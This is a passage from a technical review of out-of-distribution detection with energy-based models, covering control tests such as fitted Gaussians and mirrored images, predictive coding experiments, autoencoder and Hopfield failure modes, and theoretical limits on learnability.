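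Some of that information comes from camera processing rather than image content. Lin and colleagues show that this processing leaves traces that differ between left and right. After a typical sequence of colour reconstruction and JPEG compression, a network can tell even random noise from its mirror image. A high AUROC on mirrored photographs could come from such traces, so the test is worth repeating on uncompressed images.

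Many image models train on randomly mirrored copies of their data to get more examples. For these models, mirrored images are in-distribution, so they can't test out-of-distribution detection, and the correct AUROC is 0.5.

Since every mirrored image has an original, we can also compare energies in pairs. Suppose mirroring raises every image's energy by a tenth of the standard deviation across images. The mirrored version then has the higher energy in every pair, but the AUROC is only 0.53 if the energies are normally distributed. The paired comparison would show that the energy depends on how the pixels are arranged, even though the energy would be nearly useless as a detector.

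### Fitted Gaussians

A fitted Gaussian is a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of the training data. Its samples keep the average of each pixel and the correlation between each pair of pixels, but lose all other structure, such as sharp edges and pen strokes.

The samples now have the same m and S as the training data, so the formula for the average energy gives exactly the same result on both for any quadratic energy. This includes all the linear models discussed so far, whatever weights they learn. A gap in average energy therefore shows that the model captures something beyond the mean and covariance.

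A one-dimensional example shows how such a gap arises. Half the data lie near −1 and half near +1, with normal noise of standard deviation 0.1. A model with two prototypes, at −1 and +1, uses the squared distance to the nearer one as its energy:

E*(x) = min((x − 1)², (x + 1)²) = (|x| − 1)².

The average energy of the data is about 0.01, the variance of the noise. The fitted Gaussian has mean 0 and variance 1.01, and the average of |x| under it is about 0.802. Expanding the square gives its samples an average energy of 1.01 − 2 × 0.802 + 1, or about 0.41. The AUROC is about 0.92. Many of the Gaussian's samples fall in the gap around 0, where there are no data. A quadratic model centred on the mean would give its lowest energy there. For any quadratic energy ax² + bx + c, the data and the Gaussian have the same average energy, 1.01a + c.

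The fitted Gaussian and the mirror test measure different things. The two-pixel model's energy changes a lot when images are mirrored, but its average is the same on a fitted Gaussian as on the data because the energy is quadratic. The prototype model separates the Gaussian from the data well, but its energy doesn't change when x is replaced with −x. Success on mirrored images alone is therefore not evidence that a model captures more than the covariance.

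The argument about fitted Gaussians applies to the mean energy, not the AUROC. Suppose the right pixel in the two-pixel data is always either −0.5 or +0.5. Its variance is still 0.25, and every training image has an energy of exactly 0.25. Samples from the fitted Gaussian also have a mean energy of 0.25, but their energies vary, and only 32% exceed 0.25. The AUROC is therefore 0.32, even though the model captures only the covariance. So an AUROC different from 0.5 doesn't show that the model has captured more structure.

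Clipping samples from the fitted Gaussian can create a false gap in mean energy. Pixel values usually have limits, but a Gaussian's values do not. For a pixel that is 0 half the time and 1 otherwise, about 32% of the fitted Gaussian's values fall below 0 or above 1, and clipping them to 0 or 1 cuts the variance from 0.25 to about 0.13. Even a quadratic energy then has a different average on the samples than on the data. The samples should stay unclipped, or the comparison should use the covariance after clipping.

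The choice of real images also matters, because the equality holds for the images used to compute the mean and covariance. Held-out images tend to have somewhat higher energy than training images, so comparing them with a Gaussian fitted to the training set mixes this difference into the result. Fitting a second Gaussian to the held-out images avoids this.

Bardone, Merger and Goldt (2026), in *A theory of learning data statistics in diffusion models*, ran this comparison on a diffusion model's training loss, the squared error in predicting the noise added to an image. This loss is neither a minimum energy nor an OOD score. For a linear network, it is quadratic in the image and the noise, so its average would be the same on real images and on a fitted Gaussian.

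Their network was nonlinear and trained on greyscale CIFAR-10 images. For about the first 1,000 training steps, its loss on test images was still the same as on samples from a Gaussian with the images' mean and covariance. After that, the loss was lower on the real images because the network had begun to use structure that the Gaussian lacks. The same happened when the network was trained on CelebA.

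Bardone and colleagues explain the order with a simplified model whose data have two special directions, one visible in the covariance and the other only in higher-order statistics. In d dimensions, learning the first takes roughly d samples. Learning the second takes at least about d³ samples if the hidden variables behind the two directions are independent, but roughly d if they are positively correlated. With 1,000 pixels, that means at least about a billion samples in the independent case and about a thousand in the correlated one. The real network moved beyond the covariance faster than the theory suggests for independent variables, so such correlations may have helped it.

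If energy models learn in the same order, the gap may be missing either because the model cannot represent more than the covariance or because its training stopped too early. Repeating the test at several points during training would help distinguish these causes.

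## What have experiments with energy-only training found?

Much of the evidence comes from research on predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and learns from the errors. In a predictive coding network, the hidden layers are the latent variables and the energy consists of squared prediction errors. Fitting the hidden layers to an input therefore gives the input's minimum energy, or an approximation to it.

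### How a predictive coding network computes its energy

Call the layers h₀ to h_L. Each layer predicts the next one through a function with learned weights, μ_l = f_l(h_{l−1}), and the energy is

F = ½ Σ ||h_l − μ_l||².

The formula sets the covariance of every error to the identity matrix, which *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) describes as the most common choice in practice.

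Training alternates between inference and learning. During inference the weights stay fixed, and gradient descent moves each free layer by a small step in the direction

−ε_l + J_{l+1}ᵀ ε_{l+1},

where ε_l = h_l − μ_l is the layer's prediction error and J_{l+1} is the derivative of the next layer's prediction with respect to h_l. The term −ε_l pulls the layer towards the value predicted for it, and the other term pulls it towards values that predict the next layer better. After a fixed number of steps, the learning phase changes the weights once to lower the energy further. This is a form of energy-only training.

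In a generative network, the training image is fixed at h_L, the end of the chain of predictions, and the other layers are free. The minimum energy then measures how well the network can produce the image. In a discriminative network, the image is fixed at h₀ and its label at h_L, so the network predicts the label from the image.

A discriminative network needs a label to give an OOD score. If the output layer h_L is free, an ordinary forward pass sets every layer to its predicted value, so all errors are zero and every image has zero energy. If h_L is fixed to a label, the energy depends on how badly that label fits. For example, in a chain of three single-unit layers with an input of 1, a first weight of 1 and a second weight of 2, the forward pass gives a hidden value of 1 and an output of 2. If the label is 0, the energy before inference is ½ × 2² = 2. Inference lowers the hidden value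 to 0.2, which spreads the error over both layers and reduces the energy to 0.4.

In this small linear chain, inference divides every input's energy by 5, so the inputs keep the same ranking. In a nonlinear network, the reduction varies from input to input, so the ranking can change.

### A digit classifier and four other datasets

*Benchmarking Predictive Coding Networks* (2024) reports the main OOD experiment with such a network in an appendix. The network had three hidden layers of 512 units and learned to classify MNIST digits, with ten inference steps per weight update. Its output layer's energy was cross-entropy, the negative log-probability of the correct label. Cross-entropy includes a normalising sum over the ten labels, but not over images, so training never directly raised the energy of non-digit images.

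The team then ran 100 inference steps on MNIST test images and on four other datasets: notMNIST (letters in many typefaces), KMNIST (cursive Japanese characters), EMNIST letters (handwritten) and FashionMNIST. All four had clearly higher energies than MNIST, both before and after inference, and most of their images fell outside the range of MNIST energies. Softmax confidence, the probability the classifier assigns to its top label, overlapped more between MNIST and the other datasets. Energy gave better ROC curves than softmax, especially among the quarter of images with the lowest scores. The text gives no AUROC values, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge. If the team picked the lowest quarter separately for each score, the two curves for that quarter also cover different images.

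A more serious uncertainty is which label the non-digits received. The score, −ln p(x, y), requires a label y, but the appendix does not specify one for them. If images kept the class numbers of their own datasets, the test would be too easy. For example, a sneaker is class 7 in FashionMNIST, so it would get a high energy unless the network classified it as the digit 7. This labelling is less likely because EMNIST has 26 letters and the network has only ten outputs.

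If the label was instead the network's own prediction, and the hidden layers started from a forward pass, the energy before inference would be the negative log of the softmax confidence. The two scores would then rank images identically, and any advantage of energy would have to come from inference. This fits the reported results fairly well, since the two scores were strongly correlated before inference and much less so afterwards, particularly for images with low confidence.

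### Later comparisons with softmax

The closest thing to a replication tests whether energy can identify a classifier's mistakes, which is a different task. In *K-Way Energy Probes for Metacognition Reduce to Softmax*, Cacioli (2026) trained a supervised predictive coding network on CIFAR-10. For each test image, Cacioli fixed each of the ten labels in turn, ran inference and recorded the energy, then used the gap between the two lowest energies as the confidence. The AUROC, which is the chance that a correctly classified image gets a higher confidence than a misclassified one, was 0.766 for energy and 0.871 for the softmax margin, with one random seed and 1,280 test images. In *Cross-Entropy Is Load-Bearing*, Cacioli (2026) repeated the comparison with ten seeds and got 0.760 and 0.842.

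Cacioli argues that the energy gap is roughly the softmax margin plus a remainder that training does not align with correctness, so energy should usually do slightly worse than the margin. Cacioli assumes that inference hardly changes the latents, and in the first experiment 13 inference steps lowered the energy only from 25.09 to 25.07.

The search may still have stopped before the latents got close to the minimum, in which case the recorded energies are not minimum energies. The energy averages squared errors over each layer's units (up to 8,192), which makes the gradient for each unit tiny. With the reported step size and momentum, 13 steps at a constant gradient would move the latents about 1.2 times the gradient's size, and they moved roughly that far.

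The comparison also depends on the softmax baseline. When Cacioli divided the classifier's raw outputs by about 15 before computing softmax, the softmax AUROC fell from 0.841 to 0.789. Training with squared error instead of cross-entropy also narrowed the gap between energy and softmax, to 0.799 against 0.836.

These results are compatible with the 2024 experiment. Subtracting one label's energy from another's removes whatever all ten labels have in common, including any poor fit that doesn't depend on the label, which is what an OOD score should measure. Cacioli's network also predicts each layer from the one above it, whereas the 2024 classifier predicts from the image towards the label. The OOD result therefore still lacks a direct replication.

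*Single State Update Predictive Coding training for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) applies prediction errors to sequences. It compares predicted and actual frames when, for example, the digit in an image sequence changes at frame 635. An anomaly here is a break with the preceding frames, so even a familiar digit can count as one.

### Recognising an image and recognising a distribution

Li, Tang and Bogacz (2025), in *Predictive Coding Model Detects Novelty on Different Levels of Representation Hierarchy*, used energy to decide whether a network had seen a particular image before. Their networks were unsupervised. The simplest one predicts each pixel from all the others:

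E(x) = ½||x − Wx − ν||²,

where W holds the weights and ν is a constant for each pixel. Training keeps the diagonal of W at zero, because otherwise every pixel could predict itself and the energy would collapse. There are no latents to adjust, so computing the score takes one pass.

Minimising the average energy amounts to fitting an ordinary linear regression for each pixel. Li and colleagues prove that, after training, the error of pixel i in an image x is the i-th entry of Σ⁻¹(x − x̄) divided by the i-th diagonal entry of Σ⁻¹, where Σ is the covariance of the training images and x̄ is their mean.

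Suppose two pixels have mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.7. Each pixel's best prediction is 0.7 times the other. The image (1, 1) has errors of 0.3 and 0.3 and an energy of 0.09, while (1, −1) has errors of 1.7 and −1.7 and an energy of 2.89. Both images are equally far from the mean, but (1, −1) has a higher energy because the pixels usually vary together. The energy exaggerates this difference, however. The energies differ by a factor of 32, whereas the squared distances that a fitted normal distribution would use, (x − x̄)ᵀΣ⁻¹(x − x̄), differ by a factor of 5.7. The capped linear model discussed earlier understated such differences.

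The benchmark for memory was a 1973 experiment in which people viewed 10,000 pictures and then picked the familiar picture out of a pair with 83% accuracy. The predictive coding network matched human accuracy on 64 by 64 greyscale photographs. Hopfield networks, an older type of memory model that also has an energy function, did poorly even with few stored photographs. On artificial images, all the models did well when pixels were independent, but only the predictive coding network stayed accurate when every pair of pixels had a covariance of 0.4.

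The seen and unseen images in this test come from the same distribution, so the network succeeds by giving higher energy to unseen in-distribution images, which an OOD detector should avoid doing.

Regression theory explains why a large memory capacity is not evidence of good OOD detection. The network has 4,095 weights and one constant for each pixel of a 64 by 64 image, so it can generally fit up to 4,096 images perfectly and give them all zero energy. With more images than that, if they are normally distributed, the average energy of unseen images is about 1/(1 − 4,096/N)² times that of the N training images. The ratio is 2.9 for 10,000 images and 1.09 for 100,000. More data therefore makes the network worse at remembering individual images but improves its estimate of the distribution.

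### Novelty in different layers

Li and colleagues also trained a generative network with layers of 784, 400 and 200 units on 100 MNIST images of the digit 4. They then measured each layer's energy for the training images, 100 other 4s, 100 5s and 100 9s. They compared the groups using d′, the distance between two means in standard deviations.

In the pixel layer, d′ between familiar and unseen 4s was about 2. If the energies follow bell curves of equal width, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.92, so a threshold based on the training images would reject many ordinary 4s. In the top layer, d′ was close to 0, but the 5s still had high energy. Energy in the top layer therefore depended more on which digit an image contained than on whether the network had trained on that image. The 9s, which share many strokes with 4s, were harder to separate in the lower layers, but the top layer separated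 them better.

As Li and colleagues point out, this second test does resemble OOD detection, because the network accepts new examples of a familiar class and rejects other classes. The top layer's energy is the squared distance of the top latents from a learned average, so the useful information in this network was in the latents, not in how well the network reproduced the pixels. The usual minimum energy adds the layers' energies together, which would mix the two kinds of novelty.

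### Orthonormal weights and a reconstruction loss

An earlier unsupervised method comes from outside predictive coding. Tonin, Pandey and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection using Stiefel-Restricted Kernel Machine*, trained an encoder φ, a decoder ψ and a matrix U by minimising

||φ(x) − Uh||² + λ||x − ψ(UUᵀφ(x))||²

over the training images, with λ = 100. The columns of U are orthonormal, and the set of all such matrices, the Stiefel manifold, gives the method its name. The latent variable h has ten dimensions. Its best value is Uᵀφ(x), so there is no need for a search, and the first term becomes the squared distance between the encoder's features and a ten-dimensional subspace. The second term is an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

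Tonin and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST and tested two scores, the full energy and the subspace distance alone. They compared these with the free energy of a supervised classifier and the reconstruction error of a variational autoencoder. The table shows the mean AUROC over ten runs.

| Unfamiliar images | Full energy | Subspace distance | Classifier energy | Variational autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
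| MNIST | 0.694 | 0.997 | 0.781 | 0.994 |
| dSprites (simple shapes) | 0.116 | 0.992 | 0.637 | 0.858 |
| SVHN | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.940 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.998 | 0.977 | 0.906 | 0.986 |

The subspace distance beat the classifier on all four datasets without using labels. The full energy beat it on only two, and gave simple shapes lower energy than clothes nearly nine times in ten. Tonin and colleagues attribute the full energy's weaker results to the reconstruction error, which dominates the full energy and is similar for similar datasets. They recommend the subspace distance for unfamiliar data close to the training data and the full energy for more distant data. Following this advice requires knowing in advance how close the unfamiliar data will be to the training data.

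The recommendation also fits poorly with their heartbeat test. In a model trained on normal heartbeats, the full energy detected abnormal ones with an AUROC of 0.940, about the same as a variational autoencoder (0.939). The subspace distance scored 0.504, no better than guessing, although abnormal heartbeats are presumably closer to normal ones than digits are to clothes.

The objective suggests a possible reason. Orthonormal columns stop U from growing, but they don't constrain the encoder. If the encoder learns to produce only features that already lie in the subspace, the subspace distance is zero for every input. The reconstruction error is unchanged, because the decoder receives only the part of the features inside the subspace. A flexible enough encoder can therefore collapse this term without increasing the rest of the loss. On FashionMNIST, the term evidently did not collapse completely.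 The AUROC of 0.504 on heartbeats could come from a collapsed term or from one that varies without reflecting abnormality. The spread of the subspace distances on heartbeats would show which of these happened.

### Energy thresholds in bidirectional networks

A different kind of test searches for images that a model wrongly accepts. In *Bidirectional predictive coding*, Oliviers, Tang and Bogacz (2025) built networks whose layers predict upwards, from image to label, and downwards, from label to image. The energy is a weighted sum of the squared errors in both directions, and training adjusts both sets of weights to lower it. The networks can be trained with or without labels, but the threshold experiment used one trained with labels.

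The search starts from a random image and a fixed digit label, then changes the image to lower the energy. It stops when the energy is as low as that of the lowest 10% of MNIST test images. Any image with energy this low would pass a strict OOD threshold, so with a good energy function, the search should end at images that look like digits.

For comparison, the team trained a discriminative and a generative network separately and required images to pass the threshold for both. The bidirectional network's images were much more realistic. Their Inception Score, which is higher when a classifier can label the images easily, was 6.05, against 3.62 for the separate networks. Their Fréchet Inception Distance, which is lower when images resemble real ones in quality and variety, was 44.4 against 140.5. Many of the separate networks' images had noisy backgrounds and poorly formed digits, yet a detector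 based on those networks would accept them.

A discriminative energy is low for so many images partly because a label imposes far fewer conditions than an image has pixels. With a fixed label and squared errors, an image has zero energy whenever the forward pass produces exactly that label. This imposes ten conditions on 784 pixels, so the images that satisfy them generally form a 774-dimensional set, and most of those images need not look like digits. The same problem probably affects the 2024 digit classifier, and testing it on four ready-made datasets would not reveal this.

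Oliviers and colleagues saw the same pattern in a task with two-dimensional inputs, where they could plot the energy directly. The discriminative network had broad regions of low energy, the generative network had its minima at the average of each class, and the bidirectional network had narrow minima around the data points. They conclude that bidirectional training makes the energy better suited to OOD detection. The evidence is indirect, because they did not measure AUROC on unfamiliar datasets.

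The balance between the two directions may also matter. In Cacioli's ten-seed study, a bidirectional network trained on CIFAR-10 identified its own mistakes slightly better by energy (0.832) than by softmax (0.824). But the downward predictions contributed less than 1% of its energy, so the result is weak evidence on whether combining both directions helps.

### Gaps in the designs

All the image experiments on OOD detection used 28 by 28 pixel images. Tonin and colleagues shrank SVHN and CIFAR-10 to that size and converted them to greyscale. The 2024 experiment used a single trained classifier, Li and colleagues used five networks, as did Oliviers and colleagues, and Tonin and colleagues used ten.

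Most of the unfamiliar datasets differ from the training data in appearance as well as content. For example, photographs of house numbers look very different from pictures of clothes. The unfamiliar images are closer to the training data when EMNIST letters are used or 4s are compared with 9s. Even there the ideal score is unclear, since a handwritten O is often indistinguishable from a 0.

Tonin and colleagues also tested in only one direction, always training on FashionMNIST. Without the reverse test, the full energy's 0.996 on SVHN could simply mean that SVHN images are harder to reconstruct than images of clothes, a problem that the plain autoencoder discussed earlier also had. The 0.116 on simple shapes is consistent with this explanation.

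None of these experiments used mirrored images or a fitted Gaussian. The pixel-to-pixel network of Li and colleagues has a quadratic energy, so its average energy would be the same on the training images and on the Gaussian. It is not known whether the other networks' energies capture anything beyond the mean and covariance. Both controls need only new test images, so the teams could run them on their existing networks.

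## When does a low energy mislead?

An input gets a low energy whenever the model can fit it well, even if the training data contained nothing like it. This can happen for several reasons, and fixing one failure can make another worse.

### Inputs near the mean

In a linear model centred on the training mean, an input equal to the mean has zero energy, the lowest possible value. The average of many photographs is close to plain grey, so a plain grey image can score as more normal than any real photograph. The ellipse model avoids this failure because its centre is far from the curve.

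Lowering an image's contrast moves it towards the mean, which is why half-contrast images had low energies in the two-pixel model, with an AUROC of 0.30. The effect is stronger when the model leaves more directions unexplained. With 734 such directions of equal variance and normally distributed data, the energies of familiar images vary by only about 5% around their average, so almost every half-contrast image has a lower energy than every familiar one.

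In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained autoencoders on two sets of photographs and used the reconstruction error as the score. The table shows the AUROC for each kind of unfamiliar image.

| Unfamiliar images | Trained on CIFAR-10 | Trained on small ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Plain grey | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.175 | 0.102 |
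| Celebrity faces | 0.655 | 0.325 |
| Clothes (FashionMNIST) | 0.650 | 0.915 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The perfect result on noise shows that the autoencoders had not collapsed, yet they reconstructed plain grey images with lower error than photographs in more than 99% of comparisons. Distance from the mean is probably only part of the cause. Overall brightness is one of the main ways photographs vary, so a model that has learned this variation can reconstruct any shade of grey.

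In *NAE, Statistically*, Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026) note the same asymmetry in particle physics. Reconstruction error can pick out the complex particle sprays from top quarks among simpler ones from lighter quarks and gluons, but not the simpler sprays among the complex ones. Models that compute likelihoods also tend to favour simple images.

One remedy is a two-sided threshold, which flags unusually low energies as well as high ones. With 734 unexplained directions, it would flag nearly all the half-contrast images. It hardly helps in the two-pixel model, because the energies of familiar images are most common near zero. A threshold that flags the 2.5% of familiar images with the lowest energies flags only 5% of half-contrast images.

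A two-sided threshold also fails when low contrast offsets unfamiliar content. In the earlier example with 50 latent directions, unfamiliar images had about nine times the average energy of familiar ones. At a third of the contrast, they would have almost the same average energy as familiar images. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, point out that alternative scores of this kind are not guaranteed to improve detection on every dataset.

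Contrast normalisation solves this problem by dividing the residual by the size of the input. About 94% of the unfamiliar images' squared length is then unexplained, compared with 10% for familiar ones, whatever their contrast. But the score can no longer detect a change in contrast, and it is undefined for an input equal to the mean.

Most tests of this remedy apply PCA to the internal features of a trained classifier instead of to pixels. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025), familiar inputs usually have features further from the mean than unfamiliar ones, which raises their residuals and makes the two groups harder to separate. To address this, Guan, Liu and colleagues divided the residual by the length of the feature vector and combined the result with other scores in *Revisit PCA-based Technique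 for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023).

Fang, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, scaled every feature vector to unit length before applying PCA. With a network trained on ImageNet, FPR95 was 8.3% for images of textures but 82.5% for photographs of places. The average over four datasets was 58.4%. Normalisation alone therefore leaves many unfamiliar images undetected.

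### Learned directions

As shown earlier, the two-pixel model with one latent direction gives zero energy to images whose left pixel has an extreme value, such as (200, 0).

Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, prove that inputs arbitrarily far from every training example can have zero reconstruction error under PCA and fully trained linear autoencoders. This happens because these models perfectly reconstruct every point in the subspace they have learned. The method in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still relies on this kind of reconstruction error.

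Nonlinear networks can fail in a similar way. Many use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. Beyond the edge of the data, the same units may stay active however far the input moves, so the network behaves like a linear one. Bouman and Heskes trained small ReLU autoencoders on two-dimensional data and found regions of near-perfect reconstruction well outside the data. Sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, mostly avoided this, but with two clusters of data they produced a band of low error between the clusters.

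Contrast normalisation makes this failure worse. The unexplained share of squared length is 5.9% for the ordinary image (2, 0.5) but only 0.0006% for (200, 0.5).

A penalty on the latents helps. With the penalty from the linear model above and weights that match the data's variance, (200, 0) has an energy of 5,000, while the training data averages 1. Training on energy alone would enlarge the weights and weaken this penalty, so the weights need a limit. Another option is to set the penalty after training by comparing each latent with its variance on familiar data.

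*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-based Penalty* (2022) uses a two-sided penalty for latent vectors that are longer or shorter than expected. The expected length is about √d for d independent standard normal latents, so vectors too close to zero also count as unusual.

Scoring only the latents would create the opposite problem. The image (0, 50) has a latent of 0, the most typical value, but a squared residual of 2,500. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features* (2020) uses reconstruction error to detect such inputs.

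### Too much capacity

A model with too many latents can copy any input, like the wide autoencoder on the spiral data. Yoon and colleagues also saw this with three latents for two-dimensional data.

Preventing an autoencoder from copying its input isn't enough to stop it from reconstructing unfamiliar images. Some researchers blame copying for such reconstructions in general, and others reply, as Bouman and Heskes recount, that a small enough latent space prevents copying. An autoencoder that Yoon and colleagues trained on MNIST digits failed to reconstruct a shirt, so it wasn't copying everything, but it still reconstructed plain black images, characters from other alphabets and fragments of digits.

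Bouman and Heskes trained an autoencoder with two latents on images of the digits 4, 5 and 7. They decoded points across the latent plane and measured the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the resulting images. One image that didn't resemble any of the three digits had an error of 0.014, while the lowest error on any training image was 8.47. In a model trained on 0s and 1s, an image that mixed the two digits had an error of 0.022, while the lowest on any training image was 1.61. The mixed image's latents lay between those of the two classes, so distance from the centre of the latents wouldn't necessarily flag it as out-of-distribution.

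Minimum energy is more vulnerable than an autoencoder's reconstruction error when the decoder can produce out-of-distribution images. An autoencoder reconstructs such an image well only if its encoder finds a suitable latent. Minimum energy is taken over all latents z, including the one that produced the image, which gives zero reconstruction error. Every image the decoder can produce therefore has zero energy unless the energy also penalises z.

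The failure is hard to predict, and testing only on data like the training data would not reveal it. In Bouman and Heskes's experiments, it depended on the random seed and the choice of digits, and regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and returned after the next.

One proposed remedy stores typical codes in a memory and reconstructs inputs from those codes. This limits what the model can reconstruct, but the model also reconstructs familiar images less accurately. Yoon and colleagues instead trained a normalised autoencoder, which raises the error on images that the model reconstructs too easily.

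### New classes made of familiar parts

If two images have zero energy in a linear model, any weighted sum of their deviations from the mean also has zero energy. A model that can represent the parts of familiar objects can therefore often represent new objects made of the same parts.

Yoon and colleagues trained autoencoders on nine of the ten MNIST digits and treated the tenth as unfamiliar. The AUROC averaged 0.677. It was 0.902 when the unfamiliar digit was 8, but only 0.542 for 7 and 0.537 for 9. They note that a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

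For the digit 1, the AUROC was 0.131, so the autoencoder usually reconstructed unfamiliar 1s better than familiar digits. This is probably both because other digits contain similar strokes and because a 1 has few bright pixels to reconstruct incorrectly.

Reducing capacity may not solve this, because the model needs the same strokes for the familiar digits. The latents may carry more useful information. In the predictive coding network trained on 4s, for example, the top layer separated 9s from 4s better than the lower layers did.

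### Unfinished searches and poor local minima

The recorded energy depends on how thoroughly the optimiser searches for the best latent. Take the two-pixel model again, start at z = 0, and let each step close a tenth of the gap between z and the left pixel. After t steps, the energy is

x_R² + 0.9^(2t) x_L².

The second term comes entirely from the unfinished search. After ten steps, it accounts for about two thirds of the average energy of familiar images.

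Stopping early can also change the ranking. The minimum energy of (4, 0) is 0 and that of (0, 1) is 1. After ten steps, (4, 0) has the higher energy, 1.95 compared with 1. After twenty steps, its energy has dropped to 0.24, and the order is correct.

An unfinished search can appear to improve detection. The image (200, 0) has an energy of about 4,860 after ten steps and 590 after twenty, but zero at the minimum. Starting the latent at zero and stopping early acts like a penalty on large latents. An explicit penalty is better because its strength doesn't depend on the step size or the number of steps.

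Poor local minima can only raise an input's energy, which can cause false alarms. They can also raise the threshold if they occur in the validation data. If the search gets stuck at high energies for 2% of the familiar validation images, a threshold at the 99th percentile falls among those energies, and unfamiliar images for which the search succeeds may then pass. Using several starting points helps, as does checking that more steps no longer change the energy.

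### Attractors in Hopfield networks

In the models so far, the input stays fixed while the latents change. A modern Hopfield network, which retrieves stored patterns, changes the input itself. Each update replaces the current state v with a weighted average of the stored patterns ξ_μ:

v ← Σ ξ_μ softmax_μ(β ξ_μ·v).

The softmax gives the most weight to the patterns that best match v, and β controls how concentrated that weight is. The state settles at an attractor, a point that further updates leave unchanged. The final energy therefore reflects the retrieved pattern, not how unusual the original input was.

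Suppose a one-dimensional network stores the patterns −2 and 2, with β = 1. Its update is v ← 2 tanh(2v). An input of 0.1 becomes 0.39, 1.32, 1.98 and then 2.00. An input of 5 reaches 2.00 in one step. Both end with the same energy, although neither started close to 2.

Moriai, Inoue and colleagues (2025), in *Rectified Lagrangian for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Modern Hopfield Networks*, measured Hopfield energies using features from a network trained on CIFAR-10. Unfamiliar photographs of scenes started with higher energies than familiar images, but after four updates the two groups' energies were almost indistinguishable.

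Their solution adds an attractor for unfamiliar inputs. In these networks, a function called the Lagrangian determines how strongly each stored pattern contributes to an update. They changed it to

L(h) = max((1/β) log((1/γ) Σ exp(βh_μ)), 0),

where h_μ = ξ_μ·v measures how well the state matches pattern μ. The derivative of L with respect to h_μ gives the pattern's weight. If Σ exp(βh_μ) is above γ, the weights are the usual softmax. If it is below γ, L is flat at zero, no pattern contributes, and the state moves to the origin. At the origin every term in the sum is 1, so setting γ above the number of patterns makes the origin an attractor.

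With γ = 10 in the example, the sum is 2.04 for an input of 0.1, and the input moves to the origin. For an input of 5, the sum is about 22,000, and the input still moves to 2. An input of 200 also moves to 2, because the match h_μ grows with the size of the input. The new attractor draws in inputs that match no pattern well, but it doesn't fix the learned-direction failure.

Moriai and colleagues compared their method with existing Hopfield energies on nine unfamiliar datasets. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, their method lowered the average FPR95 for each of three networks, from 7.4% to 5.9%, from 6.4% to 5.1% and from 9.7% to 7.5%. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the average was 35.3% against 35.6%, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs.

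These benchmark scores were computed without running any updates, so they don't test the attractor. In a separate experiment on the scene photographs, the new method kept the two groups apart after the updates. For detection alone, a simpler remedy is to score the original input before the first update.

### Inputs optimised for low energy

Someone who knows the model can search for inputs that it wrongly accepts. If the energy is only reconstruction error, any image the decoder produces will work. Otherwise, gradient descent can change an image until its energy falls below the threshold.

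Minimum energy offers some protection against small changes. If the energy is the squared distance from an image to the nearest one the decoder can produce, then by the triangle inequality, changing the image by a distance δ can reduce the square root of the energy by at most δ. For example, lowering an image's energy from 100 to a threshold of 25 requires a change of at least 5. This bound requires the true minimum, because an unfinished search overstates the distance. Minimum energy also offers no protection when the attacker can choose any image.

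Bouman and Heskes recommend searching for inputs that a detector wrongly accepts before relying on it. A grid search is practical with two latent dimensions, and they suggest gradient-based optimisation for larger latent spaces.

### Why no score detects every shift

Better training can't remove every failure. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for essentially any score, some shifted distribution produces the same distribution of scores as the familiar data. The detector then flags equal shares of familiar and shifted inputs at every threshold, so its AUROC is 0.5.

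Suppose the familiar data are points in a plane whose coordinates are independent standard normal variables, and the score is the true probability density. This score depends only on a point's distance from the origin. If we flip the sign of the second coordinate whenever the two coordinates have opposite signs, all the points end up in two of the four quadrants. Their distances from the origin don't change, so their scores don't change either and can't be used to detect the shift.

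A two-sided threshold doesn't help, because it uses the same scores. Pooling the scores of a large batch doesn't help either, although the shift would be obvious in a plot of the points.

The proof assumes that the score gives different inputs the same value, and that this happens often enough among familiar inputs to matter. Any practical score that reduces an image to one number does this. The proof also places no limits on the possible shifts. It doesn't show that a score must fail on a particular shift, and another score may detect a shift that the first one misses.

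Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) prove in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* that no algorithm trained only on familiar data can approach the best possible detector for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar distributions, even as the data grow. The proof assumes that the available detectors include at least two that divide inputs differently.

One reason a low energy can mislead is that the in-distribution and out-of-distribution data can overlap. Suppose the same round handwritten shape appears as a zero in the first and a letter O in the second. The best detector accepts the shape if letters are rare and rejects it if they are common. The training data are the same in both cases, so we can't tell from them which detector is better. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) extends the theory to detectors that rank inputs.

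Fang and colleagues prove a second impossibility result, this one for distributions that don't overlap. It assumes that the family of detectors has limited flexibility (a finite VC dimension), that for every input, at least one detector in the family would flag it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a detector can accept.

Out-of-distribution detection is learnable with a suitable, sufficiently large network if the number of possible inputs is finite and the familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. Digital images are finite in number, but this is little help in practice, because there are about 10^1,888 possible greyscale images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 brightness levels. With only one familiar class, the network must also be able to represent almost every possible detector. Energy-only training instead relies on limited capacity to prevent collapse, so it can only work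 for some kinds of shift.

Fang and colleagues show that detection can be learnable when a minimum distance separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs and the family of detectors is suitable. Near-OOD data may lack this separation, and the paper leaves open when detection is feasible for such data.

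## Would a normalised likelihood do better?

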